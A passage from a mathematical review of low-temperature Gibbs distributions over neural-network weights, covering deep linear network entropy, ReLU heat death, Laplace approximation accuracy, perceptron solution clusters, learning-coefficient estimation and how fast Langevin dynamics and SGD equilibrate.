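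In 2,048 unregularised runs with 4 × 4 matrices, an identity target and T = 0.2, the singular values followed the predicted distribution, including the shift towards zero. The distribution proportional to exp(−ℓ/T), which omits the entropy term, did not fit. No theorem yet covers these dynamics, although Portilheiro and colleagues conjecture that their proof extends to them.

An earlier entropy for linear networks seems to point the other way. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network*, count only balanced factorisations, which have finite volume. For a network of depth N with d × d matrices whose product X has singular values σᵢ, they prove that the log volume is

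S(X) = constant + ½ Σ_{i<j} log[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) / (σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))].

For N = 2 each term of S is log(σᵢ + σⱼ), so S grows with the singular values. Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, study the minimisers of E − S/β for a class of losses E that depend only on the singular values. At the minimum all singular values are equal and positive, so the minimiser has full rank. With E = ½Σσᵢ², d = 4, N = 2 and β = 100, each singular value is about 0.087.

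Like flatness, an entropy is defined only relative to a reference measure, and the two entropies use different ones. Menon and Yu's S is defined relative to the volume element of a curved geometry on matrices, which they derive from the balanced weights. This volume element is much denser near small singular values. Portilheiro and colleagues expand Z_α at large α for N = 2 and find that, apart from the nuclear-norm factor and a constant, the leading term is exactly exp(S) times this volume element. Relative to ordinary volume, the logarithm of this correction is −½ log|det W| − ½ Σ_{i<j} log(σᵢ + σⱼ), which favours small singular values.

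Menon and Yu conjecture that when E has many minimisers, as when some entries of a matrix are unobserved, the minimisers of E − S/β approach, as β → ∞, those that gradient descent finds. The conjecture needs an extra condition, because E − S/β may have no minimiser. For a 2 × 2 matrix with one unobserved entry and N = 2, E does not change as that entry grows, while S increases like half the logarithm of the entry, so E − S/β is unbounded below for every β.

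### ReLU networks that go silent

The limit ρ → 0 at fixed temperature has a more drastic effect in a ReLU network. Negative weights throughout one hidden layer switch off everything after it, so a network with no biases and at least two hidden layers computes the zero function on a region of parameter space with positive volume. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to infinity whenever one scales up a non-zero function, the probability of the zero function tends to 1 as ρ → 0, which they call neural heat death.

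To prove this, we write θ = ξ/√α, where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. A degree-D network's outputs at θ are its outputs at ξ multiplied by α^(−D/2). As α → 0, the outputs diverge outside the silent region, so exp(−βℓ) goes to zero there. Inside the region the outputs are zero, so exp(−βℓ) stays at exp(−βℓ(0)). In the limit, only the silent region contributes to the average over ξ.

At low temperature, the prior must be extremely wide before the silent region holds much of the probability. Take f(x) = v max(0, ux) with the training example x = 1, y = 1. The silent half-plane u ≤ 0 has loss ½, so at β = 100 its density carries a factor of e^(−50), and it reaches probability ½ only when the prior variance 1/α of each weight is about 2 × 10²². If the prior stays fixed and β grows, the half-plane's probability goes to zero.

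Portilheiro and colleagues observed heat death in a network with three hidden layers of three units, trained on two examples with targets 0.5 and 1. In 512 unregularised runs to t = 320, the share of silent networks and the mean loss both rose steadily. With ρ between 0.003 and 0.1, the share settled at its value under the Gibbs distribution. These runs used T = 0.2, at which the zero function's loss of 0.31 reduces the density only to 0.21 times its value at zero loss. At β = 100 the factor would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

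## How low the temperature must be when there are many parameters

A temperature of 0.2 was too high to suppress the silent ReLU networks. Whether a temperature counts as low depends mainly on the network's codimension c, the number of weight directions that the data constrain.

Near a regular minimum set the mean excess loss is about c/(2β), so a mean within ε of the minimum requires

β ≥ c/(2ε).

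With 2,000 examples and 10 outputs, c is 20,000, and reaching ε = 0.01 requires β = 10⁶. The total number of weights does not affect this threshold. The threshold is sharp because the Gamma distribution is narrow relative to its mean when c is large. At half this β, an excess of 0.01 would be 50 standard deviations below the mean.

If β multiplies the average loss over n examples, the same formula becomes β/n ≥ k/(2ε) for k outputs, where ε is now the excess loss per example. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, places the boundary between high and low temperature at β = n, because most generalisation bounds become vacuous when β > n. For squared loss and one output, β = n is still a very high temperature, because the formula gives an excess of ½ per example, the loss of a network that outputs 0 on labels of ±1. An excess of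 0.01 per example requires β = 50n.

The loss function matters as much as the network. If the loss only counts misclassified examples, and some weights classify every example correctly with a margin, small changes to those weights keep the loss at zero. Maurer shows that if the prior also has positive density, the zero-loss set has positive prior probability. Then c = 0, and F tends to a finite limit as β grows.

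### The error of the expansion

The mean loss is the easiest quantity to approximate. The free energy F is harder, because a small relative error in the loss gets multiplied by a large β. For example, with d = 20,000 weights, no prior, the loss ½|θ|² + ¼|θ|⁴ and β = 10⁶, a typical draw has |θ|² close to 0.02. The quartic term is then about 1% of the loss, so Laplace's formula gives the mean loss to within about 1%. But β times the quartic term is about 100, and Laplace's formula for F is too low by 98. The leading correction to F is d²/(4β), so reducing the error to 0.1 takes β = 10⁹, a thousand times the value that brings the mean loss to 0.01.

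The ratio d²/β is typical. Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, proved that the classical expansion of ∫exp(−βL)dθ remains valid when d grows with β, with each successive correction bounded by a higher power of τ²d²/β. The factor τ measures how fast the higher derivatives of the loss grow with d. For a quartic loss the k-th correction has exactly the order (d²/β)^k, so one cannot improve the bound in general. (The statistical literature writes n where this formula has β, because there the exponent is n times an average over n examples.)

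The error of the Gaussian approximation to the density itself comes mostly from the cubic term in the Taylor series. If we rescale the weights so that the Gaussian has unit variance in every direction, the third derivatives are of order 1/√β, and a typical draw lies at distance √d from the centre. Multiplying the largest third derivative by the cube of this distance gives d^(3/2)/√β, which is small only if β is much larger than d³, the condition in most earlier work. This estimate is too large because it assumes the draw points in the worst direction. In a random direction, most of the d³ terms in the cubic cancel, and its root-mean-square size is at most of order d/√β.

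Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, turned this estimate into upper and lower bounds. In a logistic regression model, the total variation distance between the density and its Gaussian approximation is at least a constant times d/√β, so β ≫ d² is necessary in general. In a multinomial model, the requirement is stricter by a factor that can grow with d. Adding an explicit cubic correction for skewness reduces the error bound from order d/√β to order d²/β.

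For the ordinary Bayesian posterior, where β = n, the condition requires the number of examples to exceed the square of the number of weights. A network with 400,000 weights would need far more than 10¹¹ examples. These theorems also assume one global minimiser with a positive definite Hessian, but an interpolating network with d > nk has a continuous set of minimisers.

The dual model over outputs gives a usable substitute. Its loss is exactly quadratic, so all of the error comes from the prior density A₁ of the outputs. Averaging A₁ over a Gaussian of variance 1/β around the labels gives

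F(β) ≈ (c/2) log(β/2π) − log A₁(y) − ΔA₁(y) / (2βA₁(y)),

where Δ adds up the second derivatives over all c outputs. The last term reproduces the corrections found earlier for linear regression and for the hyperbola uv = 1. For a regular interpolating network, the expansion is therefore accurate when β is much larger than |ΔA₁/A₁| at the labels, and higher terms are small too. Neither d² nor c² decides this by itself. The ratio can be modest if A₁ varies slowly around y, and it can be enormous if the network finds some combinations of outputs hard to produce.

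### Small eigenvalues of the tangent kernel

Small eigenvalues of JJᵀ mark those hard combinations. In a linear model with Gaussian priors of variance s², the data narrow the distribution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ only when βs²κ is well above 1. At inverse temperature β, the effective number of constrained directions is

p(β) = Σᵢ βs²κᵢ / (1 + βs²κᵢ),

which approaches c only when β is far above 1/(s²κ) for the smallest eigenvalue.

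Suppose s = 1, there are 2,000 examples and one output, and the eigenvalues fall off as κᵢ = 1000/i². The smallest eigenvalue is then 0.00025.

| β | Effective number of constrained directions (limit 2,000) |
|---|---|
| 10² | 447 |
| 10⁴ | 1,783 |
| 10⁶ | 1,997 |

This delay can be invisible in the mean loss. If the labels come from the model itself, with noise of variance 1/β, the mean loss averaged over datasets is exactly c/(2β), whatever the eigenvalues are. The distribution narrows in fewer than c directions, which lowers the loss, but the labels stay unfitted in the remaining directions, which on average raises it by the same amount. In the example, estimating the number of constrained directions from the mean loss at β = 100 would give 2,000, although the effective number is 447.

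The free energy is much more sensitive. If the labels in the example have noise of variance 0.01, the error of the low-temperature expansion averages about −3.2 × 10⁷/β, so its magnitude falls to 0.1 only at β ≈ 3 × 10⁸. The mean excess loss falls to 0.01 at β = 10⁵. The Bayesian posterior for this noise variance has β = 100, so the expansion becomes accurate only at temperatures millions of times lower.

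*Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (Spokoiny, 2022) uses an effective dimension that equals p(β) in this setting. A prior can keep it small even when the number of weights is infinite. In Spokoiny's theorems, the posterior concentrates if the effective dimension is much smaller than n, while the guarantee for the Gaussian approximation requires its cube to be much smaller than n. This power is higher than in Katsevich's bounds, but flat directions no longer add to the dimension. However, the log-density must be strongly concave, or at least concave in a region that holds nearly all the probability. Linear models with Gaussian priors satisfy this condition, but a network whose minimisers form a curved set in weight space generally does not.

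Nonlinear problems can have extremely small Hessian eigenvalues. In *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, Katsevich (2023) gives the example of inverse problems, which recover a cause from indirect measurements. In some of them, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian shrinks as a power of d or even exponentially in d. Small eigenvalues enlarge the constants in front of d/√β and d²/β, so those constants can grow with d.

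### Many weights first, low temperature second

Statistical physicists usually take the limits in the opposite order. They let the number of weights N and the number of examples P go to infinity together at a fixed ratio P/N, compute the free energy per weight at fixed β, and only then let β grow. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews this method for combinatorial optimisation and neural networks.

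If the size goes to infinity first, the distribution does not reach the minimisers at any finite β. In a regular network c grows in proportion to P, so the total excess loss c/(2β) grows without bound while the loss per example converges to a positive value. Raising β afterwards brings the loss per example to its minimum, but this gives no information about weights whose total loss is within a fixed amount of the minimum.

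The difference is easy to count in the binary perceptron, the standard model in this field. The perceptron has N weights, each +1 or −1, and classifies an input by the sign of the weighted sum. The loss is the number of misclassified examples. With random inputs and random labels, the average number of weight vectors that make exactly k errors is 2^(N−P) times the number of ways to choose k examples out of P. So, on average, P times as many vectors make one error as make none. The error-free vectors dominate only when β is well above log P, which is 7.6 for 2,000 examples. In the physicists' limit, log P eventually exceeds any fixed β, and by the same count a fraction 1/(1 + e^β) of the examples stays misclassified.

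A typical dataset has no error-free weight vectors beyond P/N ≈ 0.833. Judging by the average number of solutions, they would exist up to P/N = 1, but a few unusual datasets with very many solutions raise that average. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, computes the typical value instead.

As β → ∞, the Gibbs distribution with a uniform prior becomes uniform over the error-free weight vectors. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a typical one as isolated, with the other solutions differing from it in a fixed fraction of the N weights. A random walk that changes a few weights at a time and leaves the Gibbs distribution invariant gets stuck in local minima before it finds a solution. Yet several practical algorithms find error-free solutions. To explain this, researchers repeated the calculation, counting more heavily the solutions that have many others nearby.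 They found dense clusters of solutions, which are exponentially rare among all solutions. The algorithms end up in these clusters, where solutions do better on new data than typical ones.

For random labels, the analysis indicates that the densest clusters break apart at P/N ≈ 0.77. Researchers conjecture that for P/N between 0.77 and 0.833, solutions exist that no efficient algorithm can find. When a teacher perceptron supplies the labels, the clusters break apart at about 1.1, and the teacher becomes the only solution at about 1.25. In a network with fixed random hidden units and binary output weights, adding enough weights creates a large connected cluster, and the tested algorithms then fit the data. However, the uniform distribution over solutions is still concentrated almost entirely on isolated points that generalise poorly.

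Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, found that when the loss counts errors, isolated weight vectors dominate the Gibbs distribution at every finite temperature. They attribute this to the jump in the loss where an example crosses the decision boundary. If misclassifying an example by an amount a instead adds a^γ to the loss, the isolated structure disappears at finite β for γ > ½ but returns as β → ∞. Two losses with the same minimisers and the same zero-temperature limit can therefore behave very differently at every positive temperature.

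Malatesta and colleagues also found dense clusters of weight vectors that make some errors. These clusters persist at values of P/N where error-free clusters have already broken apart, and they do so over a wider range when the permitted error rate is higher. A message-passing algorithm, which updates estimates of each weight from local information, found weights in these clusters. When a teacher supplied the labels, these weights generalised well even where finding an error-free solution was computationally hard.

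These results do not transfer directly to networks with continuous weights, whose minimisers usually form a manifold and so are not isolated. They do show that the weight vectors that dominate the low-temperature distribution can be almost disjoint from those that algorithms find, and that the sizes of the two sets can differ by a factor exponential in N.

### Measuring the codimension from thermal noise

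Given the Gamma law, one could measure c in a trained network by adding noise of known temperature and fitting the distribution of the loss. Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, did this for a ReLU classifier with 883 weights and three hidden layers. They trained it with cross-entropy on 300 random Gaussian inputs, with labels randomly assigned from three classes, until the loss was essentially zero. They then ran discretised Langevin dynamics from that point at a range of temperatures.

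The loss settled to a steady level proportional to T, and its distribution was close to a Gamma distribution. The fitted inverse temperature matched 1/T over several orders of magnitude. The shape parameter, which is c/2 for a quadratic loss, gave a c between about 20 and 60, much smaller than both the number of weights and the number of examples. The value of c declined slowly as the temperature rose.

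Everything so far is consistent with a quadratic valley, but two other measurements are not. In a quadratic valley, neither the Hessian nor the time over which the loss stays correlated with its past values depends on temperature. In this network, the Hessian eigenvalues grew in proportion to T and this correlation time fell as 1/T, over about four orders of magnitude.

Jules and colleagues explain this with the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Most examples are classified so well that they add almost nothing to the loss. A few lie near the decision boundary, and the loss on one of these rises exponentially as the weights move toward misclassifying it. The weights fluctuate within a nearly flat region between exponential walls, and a higher temperature pushes them further up the walls, where the curvature is larger.

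Their one-dimensional model has the loss B exp(aθ) with a hard cutoff at θ = −θ₀. At low temperature the mean loss is approximately

T / (aθ₀ − 0.577 + log(T/B)).

A quadratic direction has a mean loss of T/2. With aθ₀ = 20, B = 1 and T = 0.1, an exponential wall contributes about T/17, roughly an eighth as much. The denominator, 17 here, grows with T, which fits the slow decline of the measured c. The effective number of examples that contribute to the loss also agreed with the fitted shape parameter.

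The measured value of 20 to 60 therefore describes a region of weight space at a given temperature, not the codimension of a minimum set. Cross-entropy has no minimiser here, and without a prior the Gibbs distribution of a ReLU network does not exist, so the steady state can only be local. The importance of the region is confirmed by runs started from random initial weights, which reached no steady state and had a mean loss that varied as T^0.22 instead of T. For squared loss, Jules and colleagues derive the ordinary quadratic behaviour but do not test it. A test on real labels with squared loss would provide more evidence about the regular theory.

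### Measuring the free energy

F depends on the whole prior, so local fluctuations are not enough to find it. Averaging exp(−βL) over weights drawn from the prior does not work either, because weights with low loss are too rare to find by random sampling. Maurer gives orders of magnitude for a problem like MNIST, with 10,000 training examples, β = 10⁵ and a test error of 1%. For the generalisation bound to match that error, weights with a training loss below 0.001 must have a prior probability of about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

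Maurer and colleagues instead used the fact that F is the area under the mean-loss curve. In the comparison of true and random labels described earlier, the network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. At each of several values of β, they ran noisy gradient descent until a slow running average of the loss stopped falling, and used a faster running average to estimate the mean loss. They multiplied each gap between neighbouring values of β by the estimate at the smaller β and added up the products. Because the mean loss never rises with β, this sum would be an upper bound on F if the estimates were exact.

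The coarse grid makes the estimate much looser. In the run with 8,000 true labels, the first grid points were β = 0, 500 and 1,000. Using the training errors given earlier for these points in place of the loss, the area up to β = 1,000 is at least 135 by the colder-end rule and at most 335 by the warmer-end rule. The generalisation bound multiplies the area by 2/n, which gives 0.034 and 0.084. A finer grid at small β would narrow this gap with little extra computation.

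The error from the finite step size is harder to fix. For a network with about 400,000 weights, the available theory guarantees a small enough bias only for steps of order 10⁻⁷, even under generous assumptions, and the experiments used 0.01. The calibration factor fitted on random labels corrects for both this error and any looseness in the bound. It ranged from 0.08 for a convolutional network on MNIST to 0.89 for a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It varied little across ten random seeds (0.75 ± 0.02 on MNIST), so the discrepancy is systematic. The absolute values of F are therefore uncertain by a large factor, but the comparison between true and random labels requires only that the errors be similar in both cases.

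The relative values of the bounds do seem informative. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds computed from the area up to β = 1,000 rank three architectures in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000.

| Data and network | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
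| MNIST, convolutional | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 |

On the full ten-class MNIST task the bounds were looser, at 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034.

Even the coldest of these runs were not very cold by the criterion c/(2β). With 8,000 examples, β = 64,000 is only 8n, where a regular squared loss would still have an excess of 1/16 per example. The comparison is rough because the experiments used a bounded cross-entropy, but the error on random labels was still about 0.1. The measurements therefore cover the range in which F builds up and do not test the asymptotic formula (c/2) log β.

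### Estimating the learning coefficient near trained weights

For large networks the quantity that researchers estimate most often is the local learning coefficient, λ for a prior confined to a neighbourhood of the trained weights θ*. The usual estimator relies on the relation between mean loss and temperature. One runs a Langevin sampler from θ*, adds a quadratic penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to βL to keep the sampler nearby, and reports

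λ̂ = β (mean sampled loss − L(θ*)).

The customary β for an average loss is n/log n, following Watanabe. For n = 2,000 this is about 263, well below n, so the estimate reflects the population loss more than the fixed training set. The estimate should not approach nk/2, even for a network that interpolates its data.

A single quadratic direction of curvature κ should contribute ½ to λ̂, and it shows the two main sources of bias:

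- The penalty reduces the contribution to ½ βκ/(βκ + γ). With β = 1,000, γ = 100 and κ = 0.01, this is 0.045, so the estimate misses most of the direction.
- A step size η without a correction step raises it to ½/(1 − ηκ/2). For ηκ = 0.5 the contribution is 0.67, and for ηκ ≥ 2 the sampler diverges.

Flat directions therefore lower the estimate and steep ones raise it. When a network's eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, no choice of γ and η avoids both errors. The estimate is also too low if the run is too short, because the sampler starts at θ* and needs time to climb to the typical loss. If θ* is not a minimiser, the sampler can reach losses below L(θ*), which can even make λ̂ negative.

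Even exact sampling would leave a bias at a crossing like that of the two-weight network with label 0. There, β times the mean loss approaches λ from below, and the gap shrinks only as fast as 1/log β.

Few networks have a known λ against which to check an estimate. Sampling gave estimates that were too low for the networks with shared weight matrices that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues studied, but those networks have only two free parameters, so the test covers only small, very degenerate cases. For networks with thousands of weights or more, it is safer to use estimates of λ to compare models sampled with the same β, γ and η than to treat them as absolute counts of constrained directions.

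## Whether noisy training reaches the low-temperature distribution

At low temperature, Langevin dynamics approaches its equilibrium, the Gibbs distribution, in two stages. When a sampler starts at trained weights, its loss soon rises to the typical value, but the sampler needs much longer to spread over M.

### Fast descent and slow drift

In the first stage the noise has little effect, and the weights follow gradient descent toward M. If no saddle or plateau slows them, they get close to M in a time that grows like log β. Near M the noise balances the gradient. In a direction normal to M with curvature κ, the variance of the displacement settles to 1/(βκ) within a time of order 1/κ.

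In the second stage the weights move along M, where the loss is constant. Noise alone carries them a distance of order √(t/β) in time t, so covering a fixed distance takes a time of order β. There is also a systematic drift. Suppose for simplicity that M is flat, and write p for the position along M and t for the displacement across it. The loss is L* + ½tᵀH(p)t, so its negative gradient along M is −½tᵀ(∂H/∂p)t. This is zero on M itself, but the weights fluctuate around M with covariance (βH)⁻¹. Averaging over these fluctuations gives

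−(1/2β) tr(H⁻¹ ∂H/∂p) = −(1/2β) ∂(log det H)/∂p.

Adding the drift from the prior, the position along M follows

dp = (1/β) ∇(log π − ½ log det H) dt + √(2/β) dB,

where the gradient and the Brownian motion B are along M. The net flow of probability is zero when the density is proportional to π det(H)^(−1/2), which is the limiting density from Hwang's theorem. The factor β only sets the speed.

When M is curved, each random step along a tangent line moves the weights slightly off M, and the gradient brings them back. Parsons and Rogers (2015), in *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold*, track the point of M where noiseless descent from the current position would end. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, gives the motion of that point. Its drift has up to three sources: the bending of M, the bending of the descent paths, and changes in the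 angle at which the paths meet M. The last source is absent here because gradient descent always meets M at a right angle.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved a general theorem of this kind for gradient descent with noise of any covariance. For isotropic noise of unit variance, their theorem gives the drift −¼∇log det H, which agrees with the equation above once the noise is scaled by √2. Their corollary for this case has ½ instead of ¼, which would make the density proportional to 1/det H and contradict Hwang's theorem.

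On the hyperbola uv = 1 with standard Gaussian priors, the drift at (2, ½) points toward (1, 1) with speed 2.25/β. The prior contributes 1.82/β of this and the curvature 0.43/β. At β = 10,000, moving the distance of 1.13 along the curve to (1, 1) at that speed takes about 5,000 units of time, while displacements across the curve relax in about 0.24 units.

The slow stage matters less if the starting weights are already well spread. In a linear model, gradient descent does not change the components of the weights that the data leave unconstrained, so if the weights start as a draw from the Gaussian prior, they end as an exact draw from the low-temperature limit, even without noise. On the hyperbola the agreement is only approximate. Continuous-time gradient descent keeps u² − v² fixed, and from standard Gaussian starts it ends with |u| between ½ and 2 with probability 93%, compared with 89%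 in the low-temperature limit.

### Times to equilibrium

The usual measure of the speed of convergence is the Poincaré constant. It is the largest number Λ such that, for every smooth function g of the weights,

Var(g) ≤ E[‖∇g‖²] / Λ,

where both averages are under the Gibbs distribution. A large Λ means that a function cannot vary much overall without varying steeply somewhere. Under Langevin dynamics, the chi-squared divergence from equilibrium (the mean squared relative error of the density) shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2Λt/β). Gong and colleagues distinguish cases by how Λ depends on β:

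- If the loss is strongly convex, Λ grows in proportion to β, and the time to equilibrium does not depend on the temperature.
- If the loss is convex but may be flat in some directions, Λ is bounded below and the time is of order β.
- If barriers separate the minima, Λ is exponentially small. By the Eyring–Kramers law, crossing a barrier of height Δ takes a time proportional to exp(βΔ).

The two branches of uv = 1 are separate minima, and the lowest path between them passes through the origin, where the loss is ½. At β = 100 the exponential factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so a run never changes branch in practice. This doesn't affect predictions, since both branches compute the same function. Barriers between copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units are harmless for the same reason, but barriers between different functions can affect predictions.

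Gong and colleagues show that a time of order β, up to logarithms, is also enough for a non-convex loss whose minimisers form one compact connected manifold. Their proof bounds Λ in two steps.

1. Reduce the problem to a thin tube around M. Outside a tube whose radius is a constant times 1/√β, they need the quantity ½β ΔL − ¼β²‖∇L‖² to be negative and of order β, where ΔL is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss. Near M but outside the tube, the gradient is at least proportional to the distance from M, so the second term wins. At a strict local maximum the gradient is zero, but ΔL is negative. The dynamics therefore returns quickly to the tube from everywhere else. Inside it, βL varies by only a bounded amount, so the Gibbs density is within a constant factor of uniform.
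2. Find the Poincaré constant of the uniform distribution on the tube. The tube is nearly a product of M and a small ball. Diffusion equalises quickly across the ball, so the slow part is diffusion along M. Its rate is λ₁(M), the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which is the version of the Laplacian for curved surfaces. For a closed curve of length ℓ, λ₁(M) = (2π/ℓ)².

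The result is that Λ is at least a constant times λ₁(M) once β is large enough, and neither factor depends on β.

The earlier network f(x) = u²x₁ + v²x₂, whose minimisers form the ellipse u² + 4v² = 1, satisfies all their assumptions, even without a prior. Its only other critical point is a strict local maximum at the origin. Solving the equation for the slow motion numerically shows that the mean of u shrinks towards zero by a factor of e every 0.82β units of time. At β = 10,000 and a step size of 0.01, each such reduction takes about 820,000 steps.

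The theorem's constant gives a far weaker bound because it contains the factor exp(−16bS/a²), where b bounds the Hessian near M, S bounds |ΔL|, and a is the smallest ratio of gradient to distance near M. For the ellipse, b and S are at least 16 and a is at most 4, so the factor is below 10⁻¹¹¹. With c normal directions of equal curvature, the factor is at most exp(−16c). The theorem establishes how the time scales with β, but its constants give no useful estimate of the time.

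The logarithms can also contribute a power of β. The time to reach a given accuracy is proportional to β times the logarithm of the initial chi-squared divergence. If the starting distribution puts a fixed probability on parameters whose loss is well above the minimum, that divergence grows exponentially in β, and the guaranteed time is of order β². Fast descent to M suggests that the true time is shorter.

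### The assumptions on real networks

The theorem requires the manifold M to be compact. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, and the rescaling of ReLU units is only one reason. If the last hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, the output weights can move arbitrarily far in some directions without changing any training output. M then contains whole straight lines, so it is not compact, whatever the activation.

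A Gaussian prior confines the distribution, but the force it adds to the dynamics weakens as β grows, whereas Gong and colleagues keep the loss fixed. In a linear model with prior variance s², the directions that the loss leaves unconstrained relax in a time βs². For β = 10⁶, this is 10⁶ if s² = 1, but only 1,000 if s² = 0.001 for each weight, as in a wide network with the usual scaling.

Masiha and colleagues note that if a twice continuously differentiable loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality on all of weight space, its set of minimisers is either a single point or unbounded. The inequality therefore cannot hold globally when M is compact and has positive dimension. In that case the loss must have critical points that are not minimisers, such as the maximum inside the ellipse.

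The condition that every other critical point is a strict local maximum also rules out regular interpolating networks with more than one independent training equation, unless M is a single point. As the level rises from just above L* to infinity, the region of weight space where the loss is below that level starts as a thin tube around M and changes its topology only when the level passes a critical point. At a strict local maximum, the region gains a d-dimensional ball, which can fill only a cavity enclosed by a surface of dimension d − 1. The region must end as the whole of weight space, which has no holes, so M must be such a surface or a single point. With more than one independent training equation, M has dimension less than d − 1.

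For example, let f(x) = (u² + v²)x₁ + wx₂ with the examples (1, 0), labelled 1, and (0, 1), labelled 0. The minimisers form the circle u² + v² = 1, w = 0. At its centre the loss has a maximum in u and v but a minimum in w, so the centre is a saddle. The dynamics still equilibrates in a time of order β, because w evolves independently of the other two weights. The saddle causes no delay, so the assumption is a limitation of the theorem here.

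A footnote by Gong and colleagues relaxes the assumption to strict saddles, which have at least one direction of negative curvature, if M is already known to be connected. The first step of the proof would then need to change, since ΔL can be positive at a strict saddle. Even this weaker condition fails for networks without biases that have at least three layers of weights and an activation that is zero at zero. Every first and second derivative of the output is zero at the origin in these networks, so the Hessian of the loss is zero there.

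Experiments also show slow relaxation, though in a different geometry. Jules and colleagues heated a ReLU classifier from its trained weights and found that the correlation time of the loss grew in proportion to β. Multiplying this time by the temperature gives a squared distance in weight space that does not depend on temperature, as expected for diffusion over a fixed distance. When they switched off the gradient and let noise alone move the weights, the loss hardly changed within this distance and rose by orders of magnitude beyond it.

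The correlation of the loss decayed only logarithmically at long times, which suggests a wide range of relaxation times. Jules and colleagues also note that directions of very low stiffness would not equilibrate during a run. A steady loss is therefore weak evidence that the weights have spread over M.

### Low training loss without equilibrium

Some guarantees do not require the dynamics to equilibrate. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, bound the expected training loss of a wide network at every time. The network has one output, no biases, L hidden layers of width m and a smooth bounded activation that is zero at zero, such as tanh. The loss is half the average squared error over n examples. The weights are initialized from the Gaussian prior and follow Langevin dynamics with the matching weight decay.

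Let λ₁ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of expected inner products between the first layer's activations on different examples. For data spread evenly over a sphere, it stays above a positive constant as n grows. With ordinary unscaled layers, the theorem requires, up to constants and logarithms,

β ≥ n/λ₁ and m ≥ βn/λ₁.

The expected loss then falls toward a floor at a rate proportional to λ₁m/n, which does not depend on the temperature. If λ₁ is constant, the floor is of order

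β exp(−c₂m/(βn log n)) + nʳ/β,

where c₂ is a constant, r = 1 for one hidden layer and r = 2 for deeper networks. For one hidden layer, n/β has the same order as the excess loss n/(2β) that the equilibrium distribution has near a regular M.

The proof uses the fact that the divergence of the weights' distribution from the Gibbs distribution never increases. Because the dynamics starts from the prior, this limits how far the distribution can move from the prior at any time. If an event has probability q at initialisation, its probability at any later time is at most about a constant times q^(a/β), for some constant a. Tsipory and colleagues apply this to the event that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is too small, which has probability at most exp(−c₂m/(n log n)) at initialisation. The factor 1/β in the exponent leads to both the first term of the floor and the width condition.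 While the eigenvalue stays large, the gradient is large whenever the loss is large, so the loss keeps falling until the noise balances the descent.

The required widths are very large. For n = 2,000 and a floor of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, one hidden layer needs β = 2 × 10⁵ and m = 4 × 10⁸, and a deeper network needs β = 4 × 10⁸ and m = 8 × 10¹¹. Comparable theorems for gradient descent without noise require smaller widths, of order n^(5/3) for one hidden layer and n² for deeper networks.

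For a network of fixed width, β cannot exceed about m/n, so the theorem does not cover the limit β → ∞. It also does not place the weights in any particular part of M. Tsipory and colleagues extend the theorem to a simple form of cooling, in which the noise is removed after a suitable time. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a network with one hidden layer then reaches zero loss with probability close to 1.

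They argue that the lower limit on β is unavoidable. If β grows more slowly than n, a generalisation bound by Harel and colleagues implies that the gap between training and test loss vanishes, even for random labels. A network that fitted those labels would then predict random labels on new data, which is impossible.

In experiments with one-hidden-layer networks at β = 10n, 50n and 100n, the training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β. The Jacobian turned substantially away from its initial direction, so the noisy networks did not stay in the regime that many convergence proofs assume, where a linear approximation around the starting weights describes training.

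### Stochastic gradient descent has a different kind of noise

The randomness in ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) comes from estimating the gradient on a small batch of examples, not from deliberately added noise. This randomness differs from Langevin noise in two ways.

*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) models the temperature near a minimum as a matrix, (η/2B)H, where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and H the Hessian of the loss, so the temperature is uneven across directions. The fluctuations then have variance η/(2B) in every normal direction, and a direction of curvature κ contributes an average loss of ηκ/(4B). Under a Gibbs distribution, every normal direction would contribute the same average loss, 1/(2β).

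Uneven noise can also prevent strict equilibrium, in which there is no net flow of probability anywhere. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) found steady circulating flows in a model of SGD. Above a critical noise level, these flows stabilised flat solutions that were not minima of the loss. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the steady state of a two-valley model as a Gibbs distribution for the original loss plus a correction induced by SGD, assuming that motion along the valleys is slow.

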